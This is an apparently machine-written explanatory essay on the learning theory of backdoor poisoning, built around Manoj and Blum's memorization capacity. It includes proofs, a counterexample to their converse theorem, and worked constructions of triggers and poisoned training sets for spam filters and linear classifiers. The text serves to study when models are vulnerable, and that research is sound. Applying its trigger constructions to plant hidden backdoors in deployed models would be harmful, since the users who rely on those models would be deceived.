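# Excess capacity and when a model can be backdoored through its training data

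## What does it mean to plant a backdoor through training data?

A backdoor poisoning attack tampers with a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds examples to the training set that carry a chosen mark, called the trigger, and a wrong label. The trained model then behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated the attack on neural networks in 2017, and later experiments showed that a single altered pixel can serve as the trigger in an image. Theory lagged behind these experiments, but Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, defined the attack precisely enough to ask which learning problems allow it.

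The running example is a spam filter. An attacker takes ordinary spam emails, adds to each a mark that no reader would notice, such as an invisible pixel or a special character, labels them "not spam" and slips them into the filter's training data. The filter learns to associate the mark with the label "not spam". The attacker can then get most spam past the filter by adding the same mark, while the filter still sorts unmarked email as well as before.

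The usual check on a classifier, measuring its accuracy on fresh data, does not reveal the backdoor. If the user tests the filter on 10,000 new emails and none of them carries the mark, a backdoored filter and a clean one can give the same 10,000 answers. Training accuracy does not reveal it either, because the backdoored filter gives the marked emails the same label they have in the training set. Holding back part of the training data for testing does not help, since any marked spam in that part is labeled "not spam" and the filter's mistake counts as a correct answer. Only marked spam with its true label would expose the backdoor, and the user does not know what the mark is.

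Several other attacks resemble this one. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker's added examples all have correct labels, so a person checking the data by hand finds nothing wrong, but the model still learns to associate the trigger with the target label. In other models of malicious noise in training data, the attacker wants to raise the error on ordinary inputs, which a test on clean data would reveal. An attacker who runs the training or edits the finished model can write a backdoor directly into its weights without any poisoned examples.

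### The vocabulary of learning theory

Let X be the set of all possible inputs (in the example, all emails), and let D be the probability distribution of ordinary emails. A label is either +1 ("spam") or −1 ("not spam").

A hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers a learner may choose from. One example is the set of all email filters that give each of d words a weight, add up the weights of the words in an email and flag the email if the total passes a threshold. The true labeler h* is the classifier that labels every input correctly, which in this example is the filter that agrees with the user about every email. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing a classifier in H that makes the fewest errors on the training set. Given 1,000 labelled emails, the learner returns the filter that gets the most right, or any one of the best filters if several tie.

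The VC dimension of H is the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. For example, filters that flag any email whose number of exclamation marks exceeds some number a have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single email either way, but if one email has three exclamation marks and another has seven, no choice of a flags the first and passes the second. The word-weighing filters are more flexible, with a VC dimension of d + 1, one for each weight and one for the threshold.

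Training error is useful only if it predicts error on new inputs. Uniform convergence means that, with a large enough sample, the training errors of all classifiers in H are simultaneously close to their true errors. For a class of 1,000 filters, 2,442 random emails are enough to bring all 1,000 training errors within five percentage points of the true ones, with at least 99 per cent probability.

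How many examples a learner needs is the subject of PAC learning, a framework that Valiant introduced in 1984. The letters stand for "probably approximately correct", and Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, spells out the name: with probability at least 1 − δ (probably), the learner's classifier has a true error of at most ε (approximately correct). When h* belongs to H, the standard sample size is

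m = O( (VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε ),

where O hides a constant factor. In words, the number of examples grows in proportion to the VC dimension and in inverse proportion to the error that the learner will tolerate. It grows only logarithmically as the permitted chance of failure shrinks.

It is easiest to see where this comes from when the class H is finite. We call a classifier bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad classifier labels m random examples all correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). The probability that at least one bad classifier in H does so is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of classifiers in H. This is at most δ once m reaches log(|H|/δ)/ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H with no training errors has true error at most ε. ERM always returns such a classifier, because h* makes no errors. For infinite classes,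 a longer argument replaces log |H| with the VC dimension.

The formula gives too few examples for ERM in general because it leaves out a logarithm. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard lower bound showing that no learner can beat the formula by more than a constant factor. But *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) gives the general guarantee for ERM as O( (VC(H) · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε ), and the first learning algorithm to avoid the extra logarithm, found by Hanneke in 2016, is not ERM. With a VC dimension of 10, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and hidden constants of one, the short formula gives about 1,300 examples and the ERM formula about 4,900. Manoj and Blum assume an ERM learner but use the short formula, so for a general class their sample counts are best read as correct up to that logarithm,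 which does not affect whether an attack is possible.

The condition that h* belongs to H matters more. Without it, as Ben-David and colleagues recount, the number of training examples the classical guarantee requires grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If the tolerated error ε is one per cent, that is roughly a hundredfold increase.

### What the attacker and the learner may do

The attacker uses a patch function, a map from X to X that stamps the trigger on an input. The trigger may be visible, but it should leave the true label unchanged. For example, a spam email is still spam after an invisible pixel is added. Manoj and Blum call a patch function fully consistent with h* if h*(patch(x)) = h*(x) for every x in X, and (1 − β)-consistent if the equality holds with probability 1 − β when x is drawn from D. Their main results set β to zero, so a patch may change the true label only on a set of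 inputs that has probability zero under D.

Linear classifiers show how full consistency differs from consistency on ordinary data. Let h* label an input by the sign of its inner product with a weight vector w*. A patch that adds a fixed vector perpendicular to w* never changes a label, so it is fully consistent. If every ordinary input lies at least a distance γ from the decision boundary, adding any vector shorter than γ also preserves the label of every ordinary input. It may still flip an input closer to the boundary, but the definition with β = 0 permits that because no ordinary input lies there.

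The problem first fixes X, D, h* and a class of permitted patch functions, which always includes the function that changes nothing. The attacker knows all of these. The learner knows X and the class of permitted patches and can draw random samples from D, but doesn't know h* or which patch the attacker will use. Next, the attacker settles on a target label t, a patch function and a number m. (Manoj and Blum are inconsistent about whether the attacker chooses t or is given it, but their attack theorems hold for either label.) The attacker draws m random inputs whose true label differs from t, applies the patch function to each, labels them all t and adds them to the clean training set. Finally, the learner runs ERM on the combined set.

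This attacker is unusually well informed, since a real spammer will seldom know the exact distribution of a user's email or the perfect rule for sorting it. But the attacker's actions are quite restricted. In the slides for an October 2021 talk, Manoj and Blum stress that the attacker can inject only mislabelled "typical data" and must succeed however much clean data the learner draws. The attacker cannot pick out the few emails that would do the most harm, or delete or relabel the clean ones.

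### When the attack counts as a success

Manoj and Blum state the attacker's aim as a formal task, their Problem 2. Write S_clean for the clean training examples and S_adv for the poisoned ones. For a required attack success rate 1 − ε_adv and a permitted failure probability δ, the attacker must meet three conditions:

1. Every example in S_adv has the form (patch(x), t), and t is the wrong label for it: h*(patch(x)) ≠ t.
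2. Some classifier in H makes no errors at all on S_clean and S_adv together.
3. Whatever the size of S_clean, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S_clean, ERM on the combined set returns a classifier ĥ for which Pr[ĥ(patch(x)) = t] ≥ 1 − ε_adv, where x is a random input from D with h*(x) ≠ t.

For the spam filter, t is "not spam". With ε_adv = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the attacker needs a 99 per cent chance that the filter will pass at least 95 per cent of newly marked spam.

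The classifier must make no errors on the training data so that the attack goes unnoticed. A learner who believes that h* belongs to H expects to reach zero training error, and would suspect the data if the error were higher. So the attacker needs H to contain a classifier that agrees with h* on the clean examples and contradicts it on the stamped ones. Memorization capacity, Manoj and Blum's formal measure of excess capacity, captures whether H has room for such a classifier.

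A backdoor that spoiled the filter's everyday work would soon attract notice, so the classifier must also be accurate on new clean inputs. None of the conditions requires this, but the learner's own method provides it. ERM returns a classifier with no errors on S_clean, which is a random sample from D, so the PAC bound keeps the error on new clean inputs below ε once S_clean is large enough. The same bound helps the attacker. S_adv is a random sample of stamped inputs with the label t, so if it is large enough, a classifier that makes no errors on it will also give the label t to most new stamped inputs. The bound covers every classifier that ERM might return, so the attack works however the learner breaks ties.

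### What the model takes for granted

The framework covers only two labels and requires that neither be too rare. The probability that h*(x) = 1 must lie between 1/50 and 49/50, so each class makes up at least two per cent of ordinary data. The attacker therefore has inputs to stamp with the trigger, whichever label is the target.

The assumption that h* belongs to H is stronger, and it rarely holds exactly in practice. People mislabel emails, and two users may disagree about the same newsletter. A learner who therefore expects some training error cannot treat a small amount as a sign of an attack. This suggests that the requirement of zero error on the poisoned set is stricter than what an attacker would face in practice.

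Assuming an ERM learner, by contrast, favors the attacker. Such a learner only minimizes training error and does not inspect the data. The threat model gives it the set of possible patches, but plain ERM does not use this information. A defender who does use it is in a better position. A careful human reader could also, at least in principle, notice poison that always carries the wrong label, whereas clean-label poison would have no wrong labels to notice.

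The framework fits deep neural networks least well. Its guarantees rely on uniform convergence over a class of finite VC dimension. When Manoj and Blum raise the question of detecting backdoors in deep learning, they acknowledge that traditional uniform convergence arguments do not explain why neural networks perform well on unseen data. Their detection result therefore does not automatically apply to these networks.

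## What is memorization capacity, and why does it decide whether a backdoor is possible?

A backdoored spam filter follows h* on ordinary email and the attacker's rule on marked spam. Manoj and Blum describe this as "learning two classifiers in one". They define memorization capacity to measure how much of a second classifier the hypothesis class H can fit without making the first less accurate.

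### The definition

Take a hypothesis class H, a data distribution D over the input space X, and a true labeler h*. Let C be some family of sets of inputs. In Manoj and Blum's Definition 7, H can memorize k irrelevant sets from C on top of h* if C contains k nonempty sets X₁, …, X_k, no two of which overlap, with the following property. For every list of labels b₁, …, b_k, each +1 or −1, some classifier ĥ in H satisfies both

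- ĥ(x) = b_i for every x in X_i and every i from 1 to k, and
- Pr[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1, where x is a random input from D.

The memorization capacity, written mcap(h*, H, C), is the largest k for which this is possible. H must contain a classifier for each of the 2^k lists of labels, and each of these classifiers must agree with h* on ordinary inputs.

Suppose that no ordinary email contains a certain invisible character, and that the filters in H can give that character a weight, just as they give weights to words. Let X₁ be the set of all spam emails with the character added. If a filter copies h* and gives the character zero weight, it labels all of X₁ "spam". If it instead gives the character a large enough negative weight, it labels all of X₁ "not spam", provided the total score from an email's words has an upper limit. Both filters treat ordinary email as h* does, because the character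 never occurs there. The capacity is therefore at least 1. If a second invisible character is also absent from ordinary email, setting the two weights independently produces all four combinations of labels, so the capacity is at least 2.

The definition's two conditions imply that the sets have probability zero, though it doesn't state this explicitly. One classifier labels every input in X₁ +1, and another labels every input in X₁ −1. Each agrees with h* with probability 1, so they agree with each other with probability 1. They disagree on every input in X₁, so a random input from D lands in X₁ with probability zero. This is why Manoj and Blum call the sets irrelevant.

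The family C restricts the count to sets that the attacker can actually reach. If C contained every nonempty measurable set of inputs, the capacity would count every region that D leaves empty and H can relabel. A filter's verdict on emails in an extinct language may be completely unconstrained, for example, but that is no use to an attacker who can only add an invisible character to English spam. For an attack with target label t, Manoj and Blum therefore use the family

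C_t = { patch(Supp(D | h*(x) ≠ t)) : patch is a permitted patch function }.

Supp stands for the support of a distribution, roughly the set of inputs it can produce. When t is "not spam", each set in C_t contains all the emails that one permitted patch can make from ordinary spam. The set of unpatched spam is always in C_t too, because the permitted patches include the one that changes nothing. This set has positive probability, so it never adds to the capacity.

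### Between zero and the VC dimension

Manoj and Blum also define a capacity for the whole class, mcap(H), by letting C contain every nonempty measurable set and taking the largest value over all possible true labelers in H. Their Lemma 8 places it in a familiar range:

0 ≤ mcap(H) ≤ VC(H).

The lower bound holds because the capacity is a count, so it can't be negative. For the upper bound, suppose that H can memorize k sets, and pick one input from each. For any list of k labels, H contains a classifier that gives each whole set its label, including the chosen input. H can therefore label the k chosen inputs in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least k.

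Manoj and Blum give an example for each bound to show that it cannot be improved. For the lower bound, the inputs are all strings of n bits, each equally likely, and H contains only the classifier that labels everything +1. There is no other classifier to choose, so the capacity is zero. For the upper bound, H contains the half-spaces of d-dimensional space whose boundary passes through the origin, and D puts all its probability on the origin, which has the label +1. Let e_i be the point at distance 1 along the i-th axis. Given any labels b₁, …, b_d, the classifier that outputs +1 exactly when b₁x₁ + … + b_dx_d ≥ 0 gives each e_i the label b_i. The sum is zero at the origin, so the label there is still +1. H therefore memorizes d sets of one point each, and its VC dimension is also d.

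In both examples every ordinary input has the label +1, which breaks the framework's requirement that each label cover at least two per cent of the data. The examples establish the range of values memorization capacity can take, and neither is a case of an attack.

The VC dimension cannot replace the capacity because it ignores the data distribution D, as a simpler example shows. Let X consist of 1,000 emails and let H contain every possible way of labeling them, so that the VC dimension is 1,000. If D gives all 1,000 emails positive probability, the capacity is zero, because any departure from h* is a mistake on some ordinary email. If D produces only 900 of them, a classifier can label the other 100 in any way without making a mistake on ordinary email, so the capacity is 100.

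### Why positive capacity is enough

In Theorem 9, Manoj and Blum prove that if mcap(h*, H, C_t) is at least 1, the attacker can meet all the conditions of Problem 2, the formal task, no matter how much clean data the learner collects. The proof has four steps.

Positive capacity means that C_t contains a set that H can memorize, and some permitted patch turns ordinary inputs that the attacker wants misclassified (spam, in the example) into exactly this set. The attacker starts by choosing this patch as the trigger.

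Next, setting b₁ = t in the definition gives a classifier ĥ in H that assigns the label t to every input in the patched set and agrees with h* on ordinary inputs. With probability 1, ĥ labels every clean example correctly. It also labels every poisoned example t, as the attacker did, so it makes no errors on S_clean or S_adv.

The lowest possible training error is therefore zero. ERM may not return ĥ itself, but it must return some classifier that makes no errors on the combined set, and so none on S_clean or S_adv.

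Finally, the PAC bound applies to each of the two sets separately. The poisoned set is a random sample for a learning problem in which ĥ is the true labeler. If it contains on the order of (VC(H) + log(1/δ))/ε_adv examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H that fits it assigns the label t to at least a fraction 1 − ε_adv of new patched inputs. Similarly, a large enough clean sample keeps the error on ordinary inputs low.

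The separation matters because a guarantee about the mixture would be too weak. Suppose the training set holds 9,900 clean emails and 100 poisoned ones. A filter that matches the training labels on every clean email but labels every poisoned one as spam errs on only one per cent of the mixture, so a guarantee of at most one per cent error does not help the attacker. The attacker needs a guarantee about marked spam alone. Zero training error provides one because it rules out errors on the poisoned emails, however few there are.

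The same argument applies to every ERM algorithm. A classifier is unsuitable if it gives the label t to less than a share 1 − ε_adv of patched inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every unsuitable classifier in H mislabels at least one example in the poisoned set, which rules it out. ERM then chooses among the classifiers that remain. Clean data can rule out more classifiers, but it can never rule out ĥ or bring back an unsuitable one, so collecting more clean email does not weaken the attack.

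A learner can avoid the backdoor only by accepting some training errors or by using information that plain ERM ignores. In the example with 100 poisoned emails out of 10,000, h* has a training error of one per cent. A learner that accepts this error rate could return h*, but training error alone would not favour h* over the backdoored filter, which makes no training errors.

### Several triggers at once

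If the memorization capacity is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors in the same model, each with its own patch and target label. Manoj and Blum prove this in their appendix, as Theorem 25. The definition of capacity guarantees a classifier for every list of k labels, including the attacker's k target labels. The attacker then draws a separate poisoned set for each backdoor. The PAC bound must hold for all k poisoned sets and the clean set, so the proof allows each a failure probability of δ/(k + 1), which keeps the total at most δ. This changes the sum VC(H) + log(1/δ) in the required size of each poisoned set to VC(H) + log(k/δ), so going from one backdoor to ten adds only about 2.3 to the sum.

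The theorem needs the k memorizable sets to match the k target labels, a condition that its statement leaves out. Manoj and Blum pool the sets that patches can make from inputs of either label and require a capacity of k over the pool. But a backdoor with target "not spam" needs a memorizable set of marked spam, while one with target "spam" needs a memorizable set of marked legitimate email. If H can memorize only marked spam, the pooled capacity is 1, but an attacker cannot use a backdoor to get legitimate email blocked.

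The number of working triggers can also exceed the capacity. Suppose spam filters have a single adjustable weight shared by all 100 invisible characters. Such a filter cannot pass spam marked with one of these characters while catching spam marked with another, so these triggers contribute a capacity of only 1. But one large negative weight lets through spam marked with any of the 100. The capacity counts triggers whose labels the attacker can set independently, and an attacker who wants the same label for all of them does not need that independence.

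### Does zero capacity rule out an attack?

Theorem 10 is the converse of Theorem 9. Manoj and Blum claim that if the memorization capacity mcap(h*, H, C_t) is 0, no attack can meet the conditions of Problem 2. They conclude that excess capacity is necessary and sufficient for a backdoor.

Manoj and Blum argue by contradiction. They suppose that one patch and one target label give a successful attack for every choice of the permitted errors. They first show that the set of all patched inputs must then be irrelevant, meaning that it has probability zero under D. Suppose instead that marked spam made up 10 per cent of ordinary email and that the permitted error was 9 per cent on both clean email and marked spam. The backdoored filter would pass at least 91 per cent of the marked spam and so mislabel at least 9.1 per cent of ordinary email, which is more than the permitted error. Because h*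 gives the patched set one label and the backdoored classifier gives it the other, they infer that H can memorize the set, which contradicts the assumption of zero capacity.

This last inference has a gap. To memorize the set, H must contain a single classifier that agrees with h* with probability exactly 1 and assigns the label t to every point in the set. Successful attacks for every permitted error provide only a sequence of classifiers, each closer to h* on clean data than the one before, and H might not contain the classifier that the sequence approaches.

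A small example shows that the gap is real. This counterexample is an original check, not a published correction. Let D be the uniform distribution on the interval from −1 to 1, and let H contain, for every real number a, the threshold classifier that outputs +1 if and only if x ≥ a. The true labeler h* is the classifier with a = 0. The target label is t = −1. The patch sends every x ≥ 0 to 0 and leaves every negative x unchanged. It never changes a true label, because h* labels 0 as +1. Each label covers half the data, so the example also meets the balance requirement.

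The memorization capacity is zero. The only permitted patches are this one and the patch that changes nothing, so C_t contains only the interval from 0 to 1 and the single point 0. The interval has probability 1/2, so it cannot count toward the capacity. To label the point 0 as −1, a classifier needs a threshold a > 0, which makes it disagree with h* on every input from 0 up to a. These inputs have probability a/2 if a ≤ 1 and 1/2 if a is larger, so no threshold can change the label of 0 and still agree with h* with probability 1.

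The attack still succeeds every time with a single poisoned example, the point 0 with the label −1. With probability 1, no clean example falls exactly on 0, so there is a gap between 0 and the smallest positive clean example. Any threshold in this gap fits all the data without error, and every classifier that fits the poisoned example has a > 0. ERM must therefore return a positive threshold, and the model labels every patched input −1. This holds for every size of the clean sample, as Problem 2 requires.

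More clean data makes the model more accurate but does not weaken the backdoor. With 1,000 clean examples, even the least accurate threshold that ERM could choose has an average error of about 0.1 per cent on new clean inputs. With a million examples, that error falls to about 0.0001 per cent, while the attack success rate stays at 100 per cent. Each training set leaves a gap just above 0, but no fixed gap is common to all training sets.

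Theorem 10 therefore needs a closure condition on H, such as the following. Suppose that for every η > 0, H contains a classifier that agrees with h* on clean inputs with probability at least 1 − η and labels patched inputs t with probability at least 1 − η. Then H must also contain a classifier that does both with probability 1. With this condition, the last step of the proof works if we ignore patched inputs that have probability zero after patching.

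The threshold class fails the condition because it lacks the classifier that outputs +1 if and only if x > 0, which is the limit of the thresholds as a shrinks toward 0. If we add strict thresholds to H, it includes this classifier, which labels the point 0 as −1 and agrees with h* everywhere else. The capacity then rises from 0 to 1, the VC dimension of the enlarged class, and correctly indicates that an attack exists.

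Every finite class satisfies the condition, because its classifiers have a smallest nonzero error among them, and any classifier with a lower error has zero error. If the thresholds can only be multiples of 0.001, for example, the attack works only while no clean example falls between 0 and 0.001. After 10,000 clean examples, there is about a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one has fallen there, in which case no classifier in H fits both the clean and the poisoned data. Real software stores numbers with finite precision, but this gives it only a little protection. If the thresholds are multiples of 10⁻¹², the learner needs about two trillion clean examples before it can expect one to fall in the gap.

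Another way to repair the theorem is to relax the definition of capacity and leave H unchanged. A patch is approximately memorizable if, for every η > 0, H contains a classifier that is right on clean inputs and gives patched inputs the label t, each with probability at least 1 − η. This condition is sufficient for an attack. With n clean and m poisoned examples, such a classifier makes a training error with probability at most (n + m)η. Since η can be arbitrarily small, a classifier with no training errors exists with probability 1, and the rest of the proof of Theorem 9 applies unchanged. The condition is also necessary. If a patch supports successful attacks for every permitted error, the classifiers that ERM returns on larger and larger clean samples satisfy the condition for smaller and smaller η. For classes of finite VC dimension, approximate memorizability therefore gives the equivalence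 that Manoj and Blum sought.

Even in repaired form, the theorem excludes only attacks whose success rate can come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. Suppose that H contains only h* and one other filter. The patch turns 96 per cent of spam into emails that never occur naturally, which the other filter passes. It turns the remaining 4 per cent into spam emails that do occur naturally, which both filters catch. H cannot memorize the patched set as a whole, so the capacity is zero. But an attacker who adds a single poisoned email has a 96 per cent chance of drawing one of the first kind. ERM then returns the other filter, which passes 96 per cent of patched spam, and that is enough for an attacker who needs a success rate of only 95 per cent.

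Manoj restates Theorem 10 in chapter 6 of the 2025 thesis and gives the same proof, without a closure condition. The stronger reading also appears in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), which cites the result as a finding that excess memorization capacity is necessary for a backdoor. Theorem 9 is unaffected, so a positive capacity still proves that a learning problem is vulnerable. To conclude from a capacity of zero that the problem is safe, one must also check that no sequence of classifiers in H approaches a backdoored one.

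### Other meanings of memorization

Memorization capacity is a property of the class H, the distribution D, the true labeler and the permitted patches, and it is fixed before training. Researchers often use "memorization" differently, for something a trained neural network does with its training examples. Manoj and Blum contrast memorization capacity with two lines of research on neural networks.

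In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit and colleagues studied memorization by training networks to fit random labels. For the spam filter, this would mean tossing a coin for each training email and having the filter learn the results. The filter has no true task to get right at the same time, so this tests something close to what the VC dimension measures. Memorization capacity is different. The class of all labelings of 1,000 emails can reproduce any sequence of coin tosses, but its memorization capacity is zero when every email has positive probability. A class containing only h* and one backdoored copy of it can fit almost no random labels. But if the copy agrees with h* on ordinary email and passes all spam with a certain mark, the class has a memorization capacity of 1, which is enough for the attack.

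*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) studies rare but genuine examples. Manoj and Blum describe it as experimental support for the "long tail theory", which holds that a large share of real data consists of atypical cases, so a model must memorize some of them to do well on new data. For instance, a spam filter might have to memorize an odd-looking but legitimate invoice because similar invoices will arrive later. The invoice has positive probability under D and a correct label, so learning it makes the filter more accurate. Marked spam in an irrelevant set never arrives in ordinary email, so memorizing the wrong label for it doesn't change the filter's accuracy there. The learner therefore gains nothing from the ability to memorize such labels, and accuracy on clean data gives no reason to remove it.

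## Which learning problems have room for a backdoor?

A backdoor attack exists whenever the memorization capacity is at least 1. Whether a linear classifier with three weights meets this condition depends on the clean data. Manoj and Blum work out the capacity in three cases, two with linear classifiers and one with functions on an interval.

### Linear classifiers on flat data

Suppose every input is a point (x₁, x₂, x₃). A linear classifier with weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. All clean inputs have x₃ = 0, so they lie on a plane, with |x₁| between 1 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The true label is the sign of x₁, so h* has weights (1, 0, 0).

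The attacker wants the model to label positive inputs −1 when they contain the trigger, a shift of 0.5 along the third axis. The shift never changes a true label, because h* does not depend on x₃. The attacker adds shifted positive inputs, labeled −1, to the training set.

The weights (1, 0, −5) fit all the clean and shifted data. On a clean input the score is x₁ − 5·0 = x₁, the same as under h*. On a shifted positive input the score is x₁ − 5·0.5 = x₁ − 2.5, which is negative because it lies between −1.5 and −0.5.

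| Input | Training label | Score under (1, 0, 0) | Score under (1, 0, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), clean | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 0), clean | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 0, 0), clean | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 0, 0.5), poisoned | −1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| (2, 0, 0.5), poisoned | −1 | 2 | −0.5 |

Any third weight below −4 would also work, since half of it must outweigh an x₁ of up to 2. Clean examples don't constrain this weight because they multiply it by zero, so only the poisoned examples determine its value.

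Manoj and Blum generalize this to d dimensions in their Example 11, with clean data in an s-dimensional subspace. They assume that every clean input lies within distance R of the origin and at least a margin γ from the decision boundary. The attacker may add any fixed vector to an input, as long as this preserves the true labels of ordinary inputs. The capacity is then at least d − s.

To prove this, they choose d − s unit vectors v₁, v₂, … that are perpendicular to the data and to each other. The i-th trigger adds η_i·v_i to an input, where η_i is the length of the shift. For any list of labels b₁, b₂, …, they take the classifier with the weights

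w* + (2R/γ) · Σ b_i v_i / η_i.

The vector w* holds the weights of h*, scaled so that every clean score has an absolute value between 1 and R/γ. A clean input is perpendicular to every v_i, so its score doesn't change. The j-th trigger adds b_j · 2R/γ to the score. This is at least twice the original score in absolute value, so the new score always has the sign b_j. The attacker can therefore choose the label for each of the d − s triggers separately. In the three-dimensional example, where R is about 2.24 and γ is 1, this construction gives a third weight of about −8.9.

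The bound counts only directions that clean data leave empty, so the true capacity can be higher. In the example it is at least 2. A second trigger could shift inputs by 5 along the second axis, to a part of the sheet where x₂ is between 4 and 6 and there are no clean inputs. A second weight of −0.9 makes all shifted positive inputs negative, since their scores are at most 2 − 0.9·4 = −1.6. On clean inputs this weight changes the score by at most 0.9, which is too little to flip a label when |x₁| is at least 1. Setting the second weight to 0 or −0.9 and the third to 0 or −6 produces all four combinations of labels for the two triggers.

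A direction can be empty even when every feature is used. Suppose a spam filter reads both the length declared in an email's header and the email's actual length. Both numbers vary, but they are always equal in ordinary email, so the data lie in a subspace. The filter can give the declared length a weight of −c and the actual length a weight of +c, and the two terms cancel on every ordinary email. If a spammer overstates the length by 1,000, the spam score falls by 1,000c. Overstating the length is a valid trigger if the declared length has no bearing on whether an email is spam.

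### Features that clean data never use

Theorem 3 extends the attack to classifiers that are not linear in the raw input. The learner has a list of features v₁(x), v₂(x), … of the input x, and a classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of them. If the features include squares and products of coordinates, for example, the decision boundary can be curved. Only s of the features are ever nonzero on clean inputs.

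Manoj and Blum place three conditions on the trigger. It must leave the used features unchanged, make at least one unused feature v_j nonzero, and push that feature in the same direction on every input. Suppose the direction is positive, and let v*(x) be the weighted sum whose sign is h*(x). The backdoored classifier is

ĥ(x) = sign( v*(x) + t · (2R/r) · v_j(x) ),

where R is now the largest size of v* on the training inputs before any patching, and r is the smallest value of v_j on the poisoned examples. On clean inputs v_j is zero and ĥ agrees with h*. On a poisoned example the first term has a size of at most R and the second a size of at least 2R, so the output is t.

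The third condition is needed because one weight has to work for all triggered inputs. If the trigger raised the unused feature on half of all spam and lowered it on the other half, a weight that let one half through would push the other half further toward the spam label. As printed, the theorem imposes this condition on every feature, including the used ones, so the three-dimensional example would fail it because x₁ takes both signs. But the proof needs the condition only for v_j, and Manoj and Blum check only unused features when they apply the theorem to linear classifiers.

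That application is Corollary 4, which states that if clean data lie in a subspace of fewer than d dimensions, adding any nonzero vector perpendicular to the subspace works as a trigger. Unlike Example 11, the corollary doesn't require clean data to stay within a fixed distance of the origin. It gives another counterexample to Theorem 10, the claim that zero capacity rules out an attack.

Let x₁ follow a normal distribution, let x₂ be zero on all clean inputs, and let the true label be the sign of x₁. The trigger adds 1 to x₂, and the target label is −1. If the largest x₁ among the poisoned examples is 3.2, the weights (1, −4) fit all the training data, so the attack succeeds by the corollary. But x₁ has no upper limit, so no fixed weights label every triggered positive input −1 while agreeing with h* on clean data. The capacity is therefore zero. A sufficiently negative weight on x₂ still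 gives all but a tiny share of triggered inputs the label −1, so the trigger is approximately memorizable, which is enough for an attack.

### A trigger chosen at random

An attacker who knows the data can look for an empty direction. Theorem 5 shows that a random direction often works for an attacker who doesn't know the data. The attacker draws a vector η of length 1, with every direction in d-dimensional space equally likely, and adds it to inputs as the trigger.

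Any such vector is the sum of a part inside the data subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part carries the backdoor. The part inside the subspace can move an input across the true decision boundary unless it is shorter than the margin γ, so the attacker needs this part to be short.

In high dimensions, the part of η inside the subspace is usually small. Its squared length averages s/d for an s-dimensional subspace, because η has length 1 and no direction is favoured. With s = 10 and d = 1,700, its typical length is about √(10/1,700), or 0.077.

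To turn this average into a guarantee, Manoj and Blum take s perpendicular unit vectors a₁, …, a_s that span the data subspace and bound the component of η along each:

Pr[ |⟨η, a_i⟩| ≥ γ/√s ] ≤ 2 · exp( −γ²d / (C²s) ),

where C is a universal constant. If all s components are smaller than γ/√s, their squares add up to less than γ², and the part inside the subspace is shorter than γ. The probability that at least one component is too large is at most s times the bound. Manoj and Blum allow half of the failure probability δ for this step and keep the other half for the learning step. Solving for d gives

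d = C² · s · log(4s/δ) / γ²,

which is of order s log(s/δ)/γ². For s = 10, γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 10 · log(800) / 0.04, or about 1,700 dimensions, times C².

Manoj later improved the bound to order (s + log(1/δ))/γ² by treating the length of the whole part at once instead of one component at a time. In the same case, the new bound gives about 325 dimensions, again up to a constant. The requirement calculated from the exact distribution of a random direction is about 510 dimensions, so the new bound is much closer than the earlier one.

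The requirement on d arises only because the trigger has length 1, which is five times the margin here. A trigger of length 0.1 is shorter than the margin, so it can't move a clean input across the boundary in any direction. A random direction then works as soon as d exceeds s, because it almost surely has some perpendicular part. But a short trigger needs large weights. In the three-dimensional example, a shift of 0.001 instead of 0.5 would need a third weight below −2,000. Plain ERM allows this, but many practical learning methods penalize large weights, which would make such a trigger harder to plant.

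Under Theorem 5, the attacker doesn't have to know which subspace the data occupy, but still needs real inputs to stamp and mislabel. With more than s varied inputs, the attacker could usually compute the subspace anyway and choose an exactly perpendicular trigger. A random trigger has the advantage that the attacker can fix it before seeing any data and use it against many learners whose data lie in different subspaces. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* also uses a random trigger, drawn independently of the clean data, against linear classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights.

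Manoj sees the random trigger as a mathematical justification for the observation that overparameterized models, which have more adjustable weights than their task needs, are easy to backdoor. The proof supports this for linear models whose clean data lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace, but real measurements usually vary at least slightly in every direction. For linear models trained with squared loss on data that vary in every direction, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues prove in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) that the most damaging trigger lies along the direction in which clean data vary least.

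### Clean data that fill a solid body

Linear classifiers can also have no room for a backdoor. In Example 12, clean inputs fill a convex body, a solid shape, such as a ball, that contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A subset of the body has probability zero exactly when its volume is zero. The classifiers are half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity is then zero, even if the attacker may use any set of inputs.

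A disc centred on the origin, with clean data spread evenly over it, shows why. Let h* split the disc along a vertical line. Any other classifier in H splits it along a different line through the centre, or swaps the two labels. If the line turns by one degree, the two classifiers disagree on two thin wedges that together cover 1/180 of the disc. Any smaller turn also produces wedges of positive area, and clean data will eventually fall in them. No other classifier in H agrees with h* with probability 1, so none of them could hold a backdoor.

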